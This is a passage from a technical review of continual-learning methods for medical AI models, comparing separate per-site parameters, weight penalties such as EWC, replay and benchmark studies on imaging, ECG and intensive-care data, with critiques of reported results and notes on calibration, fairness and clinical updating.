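Let s stand for the weights that two hospitals share, a for those used only at hospital A, and b for those used only at hospital B. The prediction for a patient x is f(x; s, a) at A and f(x; s, b) at B. If developers freeze s and a while training b, every prediction at A stays the same because b is not used there. Backward transfer (BWT) is therefore exactly zero, however long training at B lasts.

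The guarantee fails if any part of s changes, including the running averages in batch normalisation layers. A separate output layer gives only partial protection if the shared layers beneath it continue to train. In the experiment by Saqib and colleagues, for example, the Dice score on MRI fell by up to 0.64 even though the MRI output layer stayed fixed.

### Five designs and what they cost

Developers can give each task its own output layer, normalisation layers, small added modules, a reserved share of the network's weights, or a whole network, listed here from least to most separate. In *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities*, Prangon, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested several of these on one network, which makes the options easy to compare. They trained the network on kidney CT and brain MRI, froze its 1.84 million weights, and adapted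 it to chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses.

A new output layer needed 2,052 parameters, with one weight for each combination of 512 features and four diagnoses, plus four biases. The layer can only recombine features that the frozen network already computes, but it lets each hospital keep biases that match its own prevalence. This prevents the drift described earlier towards the latest hospital's prevalence.

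A batch normalisation layer has a learned scale and shift for each feature map, plus a stored mean and variance. This network has 992 feature maps, so each additional set would add 1,984 learned numbers and 1,984 stored ones. Prangon and colleagues did not test this option.

An adapter is a small trainable module attached to a frozen network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common type. It adds a correction to a layer's output, computed by reducing the layer's inputs to a small number of values, r, and then expanding those values to the size of the output. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, an unrestricted correction needs 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights. With r = 64, LoRA needs 64 × (512 + 512) = 65,536.

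Masks reserve part of an existing network for each task, so they add no weights. Storing a mask takes one bit per weight, or about 0.23 MB for this network. A second network would take about 7.4 MB at the usual 32 bits per weight.

The table gives the results on chest X-rays, averaged over three runs. Every version also has a new output layer, which the counts include.

| What changes for chest X-rays | Weights trained | Share of full fine-tuning | Accuracy |
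|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 2,052 | 0.11% | 70.4% |
| LoRA in the fully connected layer | 67,588 | 3.7% | 84.6% |
| LoRA in two convolutional layers | 69,636 | 3.8% | 89.2% |
| The same, first step reused from CT and MRI | 14,340 | 0.78% | 87.3% |
| The same, first step random | 14,340 | 0.78% | 81.2% |
| All weights | 1,841,424 | 100% | 94.1% |

With almost equal overhead, LoRA worked better in the convolutional layers, where it could change which features the network extracts. Reusing the first step learned on CT and MRI scored 6.1 percentage points higher than using a random first step of the same size, so some of what the network learned from those scans helped with X-rays.

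Full fine-tuning reduced accuracy on kidney CT from 99.1% to 26.7% and on brain MRI from 90.9% to 32.5%, while the adapters left both unchanged. Prangon and colleagues therefore call fine-tuning's advantage on X-rays unusable. But a developer could keep the original network for CT and MRI and use the fine-tuned copy only for X-rays. The copy would take only 7.4 MB of storage here, though a copy of a very large network would take much more. The reported accuracies may be too high, because the public datasets don't identify patients, so images of one person could be in both the training and test sets.

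### Normalisation layers for each scanner

In 2018, Karani, Chaitanya and colleagues, in *A Lifelong Learning Approach to Brain MR Segmentation Across Scanners and Protocols*, gave each scanner its own normalisation layers. They believed theirs was the first study of lifelong learning, another name for continual learning, with convolutional networks in medical imaging. Their network outlined seven brain structures on MRI scans. For each feature x, a normalisation layer computes

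output = scale × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + shift

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The researchers reasoned that scanners differ mainly in brightness and contrast, while the anatomy stays the same. If each scanner has its own normalisation, the same convolutional filters should then work for all of them.

They first trained the filters on three sources together, with 30 scans from each. Each batch came from one source and updated the shared filters and only that source's normalisation layers. To add a scanner, they tried each existing set of normalisation layers on about four labelled scans, copied the best set, and fine-tuned the copy with the filters frozen. This took about an hour, compared with six for the original training.

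Sources 1, 3 and 4 contain T1-weighted scans, and sources 2 and 5 contain T2-weighted scans, which show the same tissues at different brightness. The table gives average Dice scores on 20 test scans per source. The dedicated networks for sources 4 and 5 learned from 20 scans each, five times as many as the other methods used.

| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (new) | 5 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dedicated network for each source | 0.866 | 0.854 | 0.876 | 0.893 | 0.810 |
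| Everything shared, before adaptation | 0.853 | 0.834 | 0.864 | 0.380 | 0.244 |
| Everything shared, fine-tuned on 4 | 0.795 | 0.451 | 0.740 | 0.852 | – |
| Everything shared, fine-tuned on 5 | 0.075 | 0.594 | 0.071 | – | 0.785 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.876 | 0.841 | 0.715 |

Separate normalisation avoided the severe forgetting that fine-tuning caused, and it worked well with very few scans. The best existing set of normalisation parameters scored 0.461 on source 4 and 0.288 on source 5. Fine-tuning a copy of that set closed 88% of the gap to the dedicated networks on source 4 and 82% on source 5.

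However, fine-tuning the whole shared network on the same few scans gave higher Dice scores on both new sources, by 0.011 and 0.070, and a saved copy of the original network could still be used for scans from the old scanners. The clearest advantage of separate normalisation here is its small size. The Dice scores measure agreement with outlines produced by FreeSurfer software, not by human experts.

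### Adapters in large pretrained networks

Separate modules become more attractive as networks grow, because a full copy of the network for each task takes more space. In *Few-Shot Continual Learning for 3D Brain MRI with Frozen Foundation Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added LoRA adapters to a pretrained network with about 50 million weights. They trained one adapter to outline brain tumours and another to estimate a person's age, using 32 labelled scans for each task. Including output layers, the tumour adapter had 46,872 weights and the age adapter had 28,177, each less than 0.1% of the network's total.

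Fine-tuning the whole network gave a Dice score of 0.80 on tumours, which fell to 0.16 after training on age. With a LoRA adapter, the score did not fall, but it was only 0.60. Freezing the pretrained encoder and training the decoder and output layers gave 0.79 before training on age and 0.78 after. A low-rank adapter can therefore be too restrictive for a segmentation task, even when the underlying network is large.

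The age results are not credible. LoRA's average error was 0.012 years, or about four days. Chen and colleagues call the even smaller errors of two other methods implausible. They had also replaced missing ages in the data with 50. Their replay baseline fell to a Dice score of 0.01 on tumours, lower than the score for fine-tuning, which suggests a problem with how they set it up.

CARL-CXR, the chest X-ray system of Kavitha and colleagues, gives each collection an adapter and an output layer on top of a frozen Swin Transformer. The adapters, output layers and a selector that chooses between them take 2.3 MB in total. The AUROC on the first collection fell by only 0.012 after training on the second, but with the correct adapter it shouldn't have fallen, because everything used for those patients was frozen. The paper doesn't explain the drop.

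### Masks for ECG tasks

*Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PackNet, a method that removes the less useful weights after each task and reuses them for the next. It freezes the remaining weights and uses a mask to record which ones they are. *ECG-CL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts this approach to ECGs. Its method stores no recordings, unlike the replay methods in CLOPS and *Dynamic Prototype Rehearsal for Continual Learning in ECG Arrhythmia Detection* (Rahmani, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025).

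ECG-CL repeats three stages for each task:

1. Train the free weights, together with a mask that selects which frozen weights from earlier tasks to reuse. The frozen weights themselves don't change.
2. Set a fixed share of the newly trained weights to zero and release them for later tasks.
3. Retrain the remaining new weights briefly at a low learning rate, then freeze them.

Reusing frozen weights lets a network use what it learned from earlier tasks on later ones. Gao and colleagues tested this on four tasks in sequence: finding heartbeats in single-lead recordings, finding them in 12-lead recordings, classifying ECGs with nine labels, and classifying ECGs with 71 labels. The table gives F1 scores for the first two tasks and AUROCs for the last two, all as percentages.

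| Training | Heartbeats, 1 lead | Heartbeats, 12 leads | 9 labels | 71 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new network for each task | 99.04 | 99.91 | 97.30 | 92.18 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.22 | 96.99 | 92.87 | 92.35 |
| ECG-CL | 99.12 | 99.98 | 98.03 | 92.73 |

ECG-CL prevented the forgetting that fine-tuning caused, but the evidence that earlier tasks helped it learn later ones is weaker. It gained 0.08 points even on the first task, when there were no earlier tasks to learn from. Gao and colleagues suggest that this gain came from removing weights, which reduced overfitting. The gain on the second task was about the same size. The gain on the third was larger, at 0.73 points, but it fell to 0.03 when they used a ResNet instead of their own network.

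A second experiment treated five groups of diagnoses as separate tasks and compared ECG-CL with replay, using the same ResNet. In Gao and colleagues' results, ECG-CL had the lowest average AUROC, at 92.3%, against 92.7% for separate networks, 93.0% for GEM and 93.2% for MIR, although they conclude that their method was superior. ECG-CL was best on two of the five groups. Its average was low mainly because of one group, changes in the ST segment and T wave, where it scored 86.7% and the others scored at least 91.5%. When they used their own network design, ECG-CL averaged 94.5%, compared with 93.3% for separate networks, but they didn't test replay with that design.

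Masks also use up the network's capacity. If each task keeps half of the weights that are still free, only 6% remain after four tasks. Gao and colleagues chose how many weights to remove based on the number of tasks, which a hospital won't know in advance.

### Elastic weight consolidation and WUPERR

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the penalty method in several of the earlier comparisons, leaves all the weights shared and trainable. If θₙ is the current value of weight n, θₙ* its value after the previous task and Iₙ its importance to earlier tasks, training minimises

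new loss + (λ/2) × [I₁(θ₁ − θ₁*)² + … + I_N(θ_N − θ_N*)²]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula approximates the old loss without needing the old data. When training on the old task has converged, the gradient of its loss is zero, so a small change in one weight raises that loss by about half the curvature times the square of the change. The curvature measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and Iₙ is an estimate of it.

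In the earlier example with one weight w, hospital A's loss is w² and hospital B's is (w − 1)². The curvature of A's loss is 2, so with λ = 1 the penalty is ½ × 2 × w² = w², which is exactly A's loss. Training at B then stops at w = 0.5, as joint training would. In a real network, the penalty approximates A's loss only near the old weights. It also treats each weight separately, so it misses harm from changing several weights together.

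Developers usually estimate a weight's importance by squaring its gradient for each old example and then averaging the squares, which gives an estimate of the Fisher information. They square first because positive and negative gradients would otherwise cancel. If two patients' gradients for a weight are 2 and −2, their average is zero, but the average of their squares is 4, which shows that the weight affects both predictions.

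WUPERR combines this penalty with a frozen first layer and replay of internal features. In *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning*, Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) used it to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, four hours before onset. They trained a small network on data from 104,322 intensive-care patients, one American hospital population at a time: UC San Diego Health (hospital A), Emory University Hospital (B), Grady Hospital (C) and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (D).

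After training at hospital A, they froze the first layer and stored its outputs for a random sample of patients. Each later hospital received the network, the importance values and the stored outputs from earlier hospitals, and trained the remaining layers on old and new outputs together. The raw records stayed at their original hospitals. Freezing the first layer did little harm because retraining mostly changed the deeper ones. The hospitals still share those deeper layers, so WUPERR reduces forgetting but can't guarantee to prevent it.

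They chose the alarm threshold that gave 80% sensitivity at hospital A after the first stage and used it throughout. The table gives the share of alarms that were correct after training at all four hospitals.

| Hospital | Fine-tuning | WUPERR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31.3% | 39.3% |
| B | 22.3% | 25.3% |
| C | 28.3% | 30.3% |

At hospital A, WUPERR slightly improved the share from its first-stage value of 37.3% and kept sensitivity at about 80%. Both measures fell with fine-tuning. At hospital B, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.90 with fine-tuning and stayed at 0.93 with WUPERR. WUPERR kept its advantage when the order of the hospitals changed.

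The replayed features may explain more of this result than the penalty does. In every epoch at a new hospital, WUPERR updates each importance value to 80% of its previous value plus 20% of the latest squared gradient. After ten epochs, the values from earlier hospitals have a weight of only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the penalty increasingly reflects the current training data. The privacy claim also needs testing, because the first layer is sent with the stored features, and anyone with both might be able to reconstruct part of a patient's record.

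### A whole model for each site

Gonzalez, Sakas and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *What is Wrong with Continual Learning in Medical Image Segmentation?*, argue that every continual-learning method should have to beat a simple alternative. The developer fine-tunes a network at each site in turn, saves a copy after each, and uses the copy that matches the patient's site. Later sites benefit from earlier data, and no site loses accuracy through forgetting. In their view, storage is rarely a problem in hospitals, so a single shared model is worth having only if later data improve its performance at earlier sites.

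They tested this on outlining the prostate in MRI scans from three sources. EWC and learning without forgetting (LWF) both had separate final layers for each source. The table gives average Dice scores.

| Method | Public dataset | In-house, with coil | In-house, without coil |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LWF | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| A saved model for each source | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

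Saved models did best on every source. When EWC used the same final layers for all sources, its scores fell by a further 0.04 to 0.08, so part of its protection came from the separate layers rather than the penalty. The study is small, with only about ten test patients for each of the first two sources, but many papers omit this comparison.

### Choosing parameters for an unlabelled patient

A hospital that runs its own installation knows which parameters to load, but the choice is harder for a service that reads scans from many places. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that scanner details are recorded inconsistently, even within one institution, and that anonymisation may remove them.

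The experiment by Karani and colleagues shows how much a wrong choice can cost. They tried each of the three original sets of normalisation layers on the two new sources:

| Source | Set 1 (T1) | Set 2 (T2) | Set 3 (T1) | Its own set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (T1) | 0.430 | 0.032 | 0.461 | 0.841 |
| 5 (T2) | 0.013 | 0.288 | 0.005 | 0.715 |

A parameter set for the wrong type of scan made the network useless, and even the best available set for the right type lost at least 0.38.

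One way to infer the source of a scan is to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, for each source. An autoencoder best reconstructs images like those it was trained on, so Gonzalez and colleagues assigned each scan to the source whose autoencoder reconstructed most of its slices best. This method correctly assigned every scan from two sources and 95% from the third, and it lowered the average Dice score of the saved models by at most 0.01. However, scans from these sources looked very different, which made them easy to tell apart.

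CARL-CXR's selector did much worse. It chose the right collection for 65.6% of images from the first and 64.7% from the second, where guessing would give 50%. The paper reports an overall figure of 75%, but its own counts (3,815 correct out of 5,827) give 65.5%. The reported AUROC of 0.75 for patients of unknown origin covers only images that the selector assigned correctly, so it leaves out the effect of its errors.

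Zech and colleagues and Compton and colleagues both found that networks can identify the source of a chest X-ray almost perfectly, so the low accuracy is probably due to the selector rather than a lack of clues in the images. The tasks share the selector, so it can forget even though the adapters can't. Without stored features from the first collection, it assigned only 14% of images correctly. Separate parameters had moved the forgetting from the diagnosis to the choice of adapter, and Kavitha and colleagues needed replay to reduce it.

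Other methods choose or adjust the normalisation statistics directly. *Generalizable Cross-modality Medical Image Segmentation via Style Augmentation and Dual Normalization* (2021) compares a new image's feature statistics with those stored for each known source and picks a suitable set. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) notes that software can compute new statistics from the incoming images, if there are enough of them. This approach would suit a day's scans from one machine better than a single urgent case.

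The system must also detect when none of its parameters fit an image. Prangon and colleagues measured how far an image's features lay from the average for each known type of scan, adjusting for how the features normally vary together. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, this method flagged every chest X-ray as unfamiliar. The more common method, which flags images when the selector's output has low confidence, caught only 65.8%. However, X-rays are easy to tell from CT or MRI scans, and an X-ray from a new hospital would be much harder to flag.

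### New and small hospitals

A new hospital has no parameters of its own until it supplies data. Its first patients' images must be analysed with an existing set or with the shared network, and both did badly in Karani and colleagues' test. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a method that can adjust the network before anyone labels the new images, by gradually replacing the stored means and variances with those of the new site. Learning a new scale and shift, as Karani and colleagues did, or training an adapter still requires labels.

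With few labels, even a small module may learn poorly. When Chen and colleagues cut the number of labelled scans from 32 to 16, the tumour adapter's Dice score fell from 0.62 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect. The intensive-care studies of pooling found that small hospitals gain most from other hospitals' data, but strict separation prevents them from using those data. *Continual learning framework for a multicenter study with an application to electrocardiogram* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2024) compared networks trained on each of four ECG collections with one trained on all four.

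| Collection | Recordings | Own data only | All data merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaoxing | 42,299 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| PTB-XL | 21,374 | 0.930 | 0.842 |
| Georgia | 10,197 | 0.874 | 0.916 |
| CPSC | 6,696 | 0.867 | 0.924 |

Merging helped the two smaller collections and hurt the two larger ones. Size may not be the only reason, because PTB-XL lost the most and also had the lowest share of recordings with arrhythmia, at 56% compared with 82% to 88% in the other collections.

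Designs that reuse frozen weights allow some transfer, but only from earlier hospitals to later ones. If hospital A's network learned from 500 patients and hospital B later contributes 50,000, A's predictions stay the same unless developers retrain its network. Gao and colleagues list transfer back to earlier tasks as future work.

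## Comparisons of methods on the same task sequences

Replay, weight penalties and separate parameters have each performed best in at least one study, usually one by researchers testing their own method. Those studies used different patients, networks and tasks, so comparing their scores doesn't show which method is better. Ranking the methods requires running them on the same task sequence under the same conditions. *LifeLonger* (2022), an early comparison of this kind for medical images, tested five methods. Later comparisons have found different methods to be best, and much of the variation seems to come from differences in sequence length, labels and test design.

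### Intensive-care records in 2021

In *Continual Learning of Longitudinal Health Records*, Armstrong and Clifton (2021) ran what they believed was the first comprehensive comparison on medical time series. They divided two American databases, eICU and MIMIC-III, into task sequences by hospital, season, age group, ethnicity and type of ward. Their networks used 48 hours of intensive-care measurements to predict whether a patient would die in hospital.

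The results cover seven continual-learning methods, alongside fine-tuning and joint training. Four store no examples: elastic weight consolidation (EWC); Online EWC, a version that needs fewer computing resources; synaptic intelligence, which estimates each weight's importance during training; and learning without forgetting (LWF). The other three store 256 examples per task: plain replay; gradient episodic memory (GEM); and A-GEM, a version of GEM that needs fewer computing resources.

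The table gives final balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for one type of network (an LSTM) on three short sequences. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Age | Ethnicity | Season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 62.8% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| EWC | 63.6% | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| LWF | 64.4% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| A-GEM | 62.2% | 67.3% | 67.2% |
| GEM | 60.6% | 57.8% | 60.1% |
| Replay | 58.1% | 60.3% | 61.4% |
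| Joint training | 64.3% | 60.6% | 65.9% |

Replay and GEM did worse than fine-tuning on all three sequences. Joint training, which had access to all the data, scored 7 points below fine-tuning on the ethnicity sequence. One possible reason is that Armstrong and Clifton chose the learning rate and network size that suited fine-tuning, then used them for every method. They also trained for a fixed 40 epochs per task without dropout. Joint training reused the earliest patients' data at every stage, and replay repeated the same 256 examples, so both may have overfitted. The study didn't test this explanation. *ConSurv* (2025), a study of cancer survival prediction, also found that several continual-learning methods did worse than fine-tuning.

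The ranking changed on the sequence of hospitals. After seven hospitals, a convolutional network scored 52.6% with fine-tuning and with each of the four methods that store no records. It scored 54.4% with replay, 54.8% with GEM and 57.3% with joint training. As the sequence grew to 35 hospitals, plain replay held up best with almost every type of network. Armstrong and Clifton conclude that only replay-based methods are stable over long sequences. They suggest that penalties only delay forgetting, because each new task further restricts how much the weights can change.

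That conclusion doesn't hold for every method with a buffer. A-GEM scored 52.3% after seven hospitals, slightly below fine-tuning, and the paper describes it in one place as stable and in another as forgetting. Stability also had limited value here, since even joint training was only about 7 points better than guessing. The preprint describes itself as work in progress. Its design covered 155 hospitals, but its results table stops at 35.

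### MedCL-Bench and biomedical text

*MedCL-Bench* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ten language tasks, with up to 1,000 training examples each. The tasks include answering biomedical questions, checking scientific claims, finding drug interactions in text and labelling COVID-19 papers by topic. None uses hospital records. The main tests used T5-base, a language model with about 220 million weights, and ran the tasks in eight orders.

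Unlike EWC, L2 penalises every weight change equally. LAMOL replays examples that the model generates. O-LoRA and TCL train small sets of added parameters, as adapters do. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each task order. BWT is backward transfer in percentage points.

| Method | Average accuracy | Range over eight orders | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 28.5% | 19.4–36.2% | −46.1 |
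| O-LoRA | 42.1% | 35.1–47.6% | −34.4 |
| EWC | 48.1% | 41.3–56.2% | −26.3 |
| A-GEM | 51.8% | 45.1–59.2% | −24.3 |
| LAMOL | 52.1% | 47.7–54.7% | −21.8 |
| L2 | 59.1% | 51.9–69.9% | −16.6 |
| Replay | 60.3% | 58.1–63.6% | −10.7 |
| TCL | 70.5% | 69.8–71.4% | – |
| GEM | 70.9% | 66.8–73.7% | −4.3 |
| Adapters | 72.5% | 72.0–73.3% | – |
| Joint training | 76.1% | 75.2–77.0% | – |

Adapters came within 4 points of joint training, and their results varied little with task order. Replay and GEM both stored only five examples per task, but GEM did 10.6 points better than replay, so its advantage came from how it used the examples.

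Testing the methods on only one task order could have given a different ranking. Replay scored 4.7 points higher than L2 in the first order but 9.0 points lower in the eighth, where GEM also scored higher than adapters. Joint training has no task order, so the 1.8-point range in its scores gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance.

Forgetting was worst on the COVID-19 papers. A paper can have several topic labels, and an answer counted as correct only if all of them matched. This strict scoring may explain part of the difference from other tasks.

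**Computing time.** Joint training took about twice as long as fine-tuning on T5-base and six times as long on the largest model. Replay-based methods took four to nine times as long, so joint training on T5-base was both faster and more accurate than replay. However, the joint-training figure appears to cover a single run on all ten tasks. A developer who retrained from scratch after each new task would process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 datasets instead of 10. If computing time grows in proportion to the data, this would take about 11 times as long as fine-tuning on T5-base. Replay therefore saves time only if users need an updated model after nearly every task.

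**Model size.** Zeng and colleagues also tested two versions of the language model Qwen, using one task order and five epochs per task instead of ten. Fine-tuning's accuracy rose from 23.2% on T5-base to 41.4% on Qwen with 0.6 billion weights, but adapters fell from 68.4% to 59.7% and GEM from 68.8% to 38.2%. On Qwen with 4 billion weights, GEM recovered to 55.6%, and replay and the penalties also improved. T5 and Qwen differ in design as well as size, so GEM's lower accuracy on Qwen doesn't show that it works less well on larger models.

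The shorter training alone cut EWC's advantage over fine-tuning from 28 points to 7. In the same task order on T5-base, EWC scored 51.2% with ten epochs per task and 30.5% with five, while fine-tuning stayed at about 23%.

### Two hospital comparisons from 2026

King, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, also studied intensive care, with shorter task sequences and more outcomes. They trained each network on MIMIC-III, from one Boston hospital, and then on eICU patients from one of four American regions. Their own method combines EWC with a form of replay that uses each stored example at most once per pass through the new data. The scores below are averaged over the old and new sources, and then over the four regions. They are kappa for length of stay and AUROC for the other outcomes.

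| Method | Death in hospital | 25 conditions | Death within 24 hours | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.667 | 0.812 | 0.068 |
| EWC | 0.853 | 0.670 | 0.817 | 0.160 |
| Replay | 0.863 | 0.723 | 0.810 | 0.194 |
| Combined method | 0.866 | 0.732 | 0.821 | 0.196 |

Replay clearly helped with the 25 conditions but not with predicting death within 24 hours, likely because hospitals label the conditions less consistently than deaths. Coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, appears in 32.3% of MIMIC-III stays but only 1.4% to 4.4% of stays in the four regions. A gap that large probably reflects differences in how hospitals record diagnoses, so the same patient might get different labels in the two databases. Death rates were much closer, at 13.2% in MIMIC-III and 8.5% to 14.4% in the four regions, and a death label means the same thing at every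 hospital.

Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning without Continual Training*, compared methods for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays from four sources, presented one after another. They treated each source as a hospital. The share of test images showing the disease ranged from 5.5% to 50% across the sources. Their method, Latent Concept PFN, keeps its weights fixed during the sequence and uses stored, labelled images to make each prediction. They compared it with L2P, which learns small added inputs, called prompts, for a frozen network, and InfLoRA, which adds low-rank corrections in directions chosen to avoid interfering with earlier tasks.

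Forward transfer in the table is the network's accuracy at the next hospital before it trains there, minus a baseline. The baseline is usually defined as the accuracy of an untrained network.

| Method | Stores images? | Final balanced accuracy | BWT | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfLoRA | No | 0.814 | 0.048 | 0.190 |
| DER++ | Yes | 0.777 | −0.065 | 0.224 |
| Latent Concept PFN | Yes | 0.749 | 0.009 | 0.146 |
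| L2P | No | 0.642 | −0.128 | 0.079 |

InfLoRA, the most accurate method, stored no patient images, so a buffer isn't always necessary, at least over four hospitals. But when Narayanan and colleagues tested handwritten digits, with two new digits in each task, InfLoRA scored 0.714, behind DER++ at 0.749 and Latent Concept PFN at 0.794. InfLoRA and L2P started from a large network pretrained on everyday photographs, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the starting network.

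### How test design affects the ranking

The four comparisons differ greatly in how much old data they keep and how often they repeat each test.

| Comparison | Examples stored per earlier task | Repeats | Joint training included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Clifton | 256 | 5 runs | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues | 5 | 8 task orders | Yes |
| King and colleagues | 500 or 3,500 | 5 runs | No |
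| Narayanan and colleagues | 32 | 5 runs | No |

A fixed number of stored examples can be a much larger share of one task's training data than of another's. In the ethnicity sequence, 256 examples amount to 28% of the smallest group's training data but 0.6% of the largest group's. Armstrong and Clifton say that replay improved with more storage, but they give no figures and list the buffer-size experiments as unfinished. None of the four comparisons shows how large a buffer would have to be to change its ranking of the methods.

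Storing more old images won't help if their labels conflict with the new ones. *Fairness Evolution in Continual Learning for Medical Imaging* (Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues, 2024) added chest X-ray findings in five tasks, each labelling only its own findings, so the same image could appear in two tasks with different labels. On the CheXpert collection, replay reached an AUROC of 0.60, hardly better than fine-tuning at 0.55. Using the old model to fill in the missing labels raised the AUROC to 0.69.

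**Known task boundaries.** In all four comparisons, the method receives a signal when a new task begins, but a gradual change in patients gives no such signal. Some methods also need the task label at prediction time. This is easy to provide for adapters on language tasks, because a user knows whether the question is about drug interactions or paper topics, but harder for an X-ray of unknown origin. Kavitha and colleagues reported that their selector chose the right collection more often than one based on joint training, which was right 62.5% of the time. Their selector's corrected accuracy is 65.5%, which reduces its lead from 12.5 points to 3.

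In the prostate test by Gonzalez and colleagues, both LWF and EWC did worse without separate final layers, which require a task label. LWF's Dice score fell by 0.01 to 0.06.

Researchers can make a method look better by tuning it on data that a hospital would no longer have. King and colleagues chose the strength of EWC and the number of epochs using validation patients from both the old and the new source. Armstrong and Clifton were stricter. They tuned on only the first two tasks and, in longer sequences, left those tasks out of the final test.

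*Continual learning framework for a multicenter study with an application to electrocardiogram* proposes a way to choose a method without old records. Each hospital trains a generator and passes the artificial ECGs it produces to the next hospital. That hospital starts each method at its strongest protection against forgetting and relaxes it until accuracy on local patients is close to that of fine-tuning. It then keeps the method that does best on the artificial ECGs from earlier hospitals. Across four real ECG collections, this procedure reached an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.901 for federated learning. The candidates were LWF, EWC and a similar penalty method, so the study doesn't show whether the procedure would choose well between penalties and replay.

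Five runs with different random seeds are often too few to separate the leading methods. For predicting in-hospital deaths in the Midwest, King and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.863 for their combined method and 0.860 for their modified replay alone, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.006. The standard error of the difference is √(0.005² + 0.006²)/√5 = 0.0035, which is larger than the difference. Repeated runs also measure only the randomness of training, so they don't show how the ranking would change with other patients or hospitals.

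**Artificial sequences.** Hospitals don't admit patients one ethnic group at a time, and Armstrong and Clifton call these sequences artificial. They also suspect that MIMIC-III obscures dates too much for a realistic test across seasons. In imaging, researchers often create a sequence by splitting one public dataset into groups of diagnoses. *Bi-CRCL* (2026) instead combined five datasets from different medical fields and found that some methods did noticeably worse than on a single dataset. A ranking of methods from one split dataset may therefore not hold when the scanner or hospital also changes.

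### What the comparisons seldom measure

**New hospitals.** Of these four comparisons, the tuberculosis study comes closest to external validation because it measures forward transfer, a model's performance at hospitals it has not yet trained on. The methods rank differently on this measure, with DER++ ahead of InfLoRA. Latent Concept PFN had an advantage because its preparation included other images from two of the four sources. King and colleagues tested their networks on each region before training there but report only the averages after training. A full external test would evaluate the final model at a hospital outside the sequence, as Sinhal and colleagues did with X-rays from Boston.

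**Calibration.** None of the four comparisons reports whether predicted probabilities match actual risks, and Zeng and colleagues leave this to future work. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (2024) applies to continual learning outside medicine. To calculate it, one groups predictions by the model's confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident about 100 patients and right about 80 of them, and 60% confident about another 100 and right about 60, the error is (0.10 + 0)/2 = 0.05.

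**Errors in subgroups.** Ceccon and colleagues measured sensitivity by sex and age. In their table of CheXpert results, the sex gap is sensitivity for men minus sensitivity for women, and the age gap is sensitivity for people under 20 minus sensitivity for people over 60. Both gaps are averaged over findings.

| Method | AUROC | Sex gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.014 |
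| LWF | 0.68 | 0.028 | 0.059 |
| Labels filled in by the old model | 0.69 | 0.001 | 0.061 |
| LWF and replay | 0.67 | −0.002 | 0.023 |
| Joint training | 0.78 | 0.008 | 0.148 |

LWF and filled-in labels had almost the same AUROC, but LWF detected disease in a larger share of affected men than affected women. Fine-tuning had tiny gaps between groups but performed badly for everyone, so small gaps aren't necessarily a good sign. An average gap can also hide opposite gaps for individual findings. If the gap is 0.10 in favour of men for one finding and 0.10 in favour of women for another, the average is zero.

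*BiasPruner* (2024) found a similar conflict between accuracy and fairness on skin images and chest X-rays. PackNet and SupSup, which reserve parts of a network for each task, were more accurate than EWC but less fair. Separate networks were more accurate and fairer than a jointly trained network.

*Domain-incremental White Blood Cell Classification with Privacy-aware Continual Learning* (2025) treats joint training, in which a model trains on all the datasets together, as an upper bound. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026) calls it an offline reference rather than a method that developers could deploy directly. Using joint training only as a benchmark is reasonable when each dataset belongs to a different institution, but less convincing when one hospital updates a model on its own patients, whose records it may be allowed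 to keep for years.

A hospital that may store 256 old records for replay can also store the rest, unless something such as limited consent or a contract prevents it. Without such a restriction, replay should be compared with a network retrained on everything the hospital holds. Armstrong and Clifton, and Zeng and colleagues, both include joint training on all the data, but none of the four comparisons sets a realistic legal limit on stored data and retrains on all the data it allows. The comparisons therefore don't show whether a hospital with several years of its own records needs continual learning at all.

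## Updating a model in clinical use

Whichever training method a hospital uses, someone must decide when to update the model, which data to use and whether the new version is safe to release. An update cycle begins when staff notice that the patients or their records have changed. They find out what changed, obtain diagnoses or outcomes for recent patients, choose the training data and train a new version. They then test it on recent patients and on the kinds of patient the old version handled well. If it passes, they release it and keep the old version in case they need to return to it.

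Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 specialists for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* and found no well-established monitoring system, even at large academic centres. One interviewee described a laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. A model retrained on those results would have learned the errors, so a change in the data shouldn't automatically trigger retraining.

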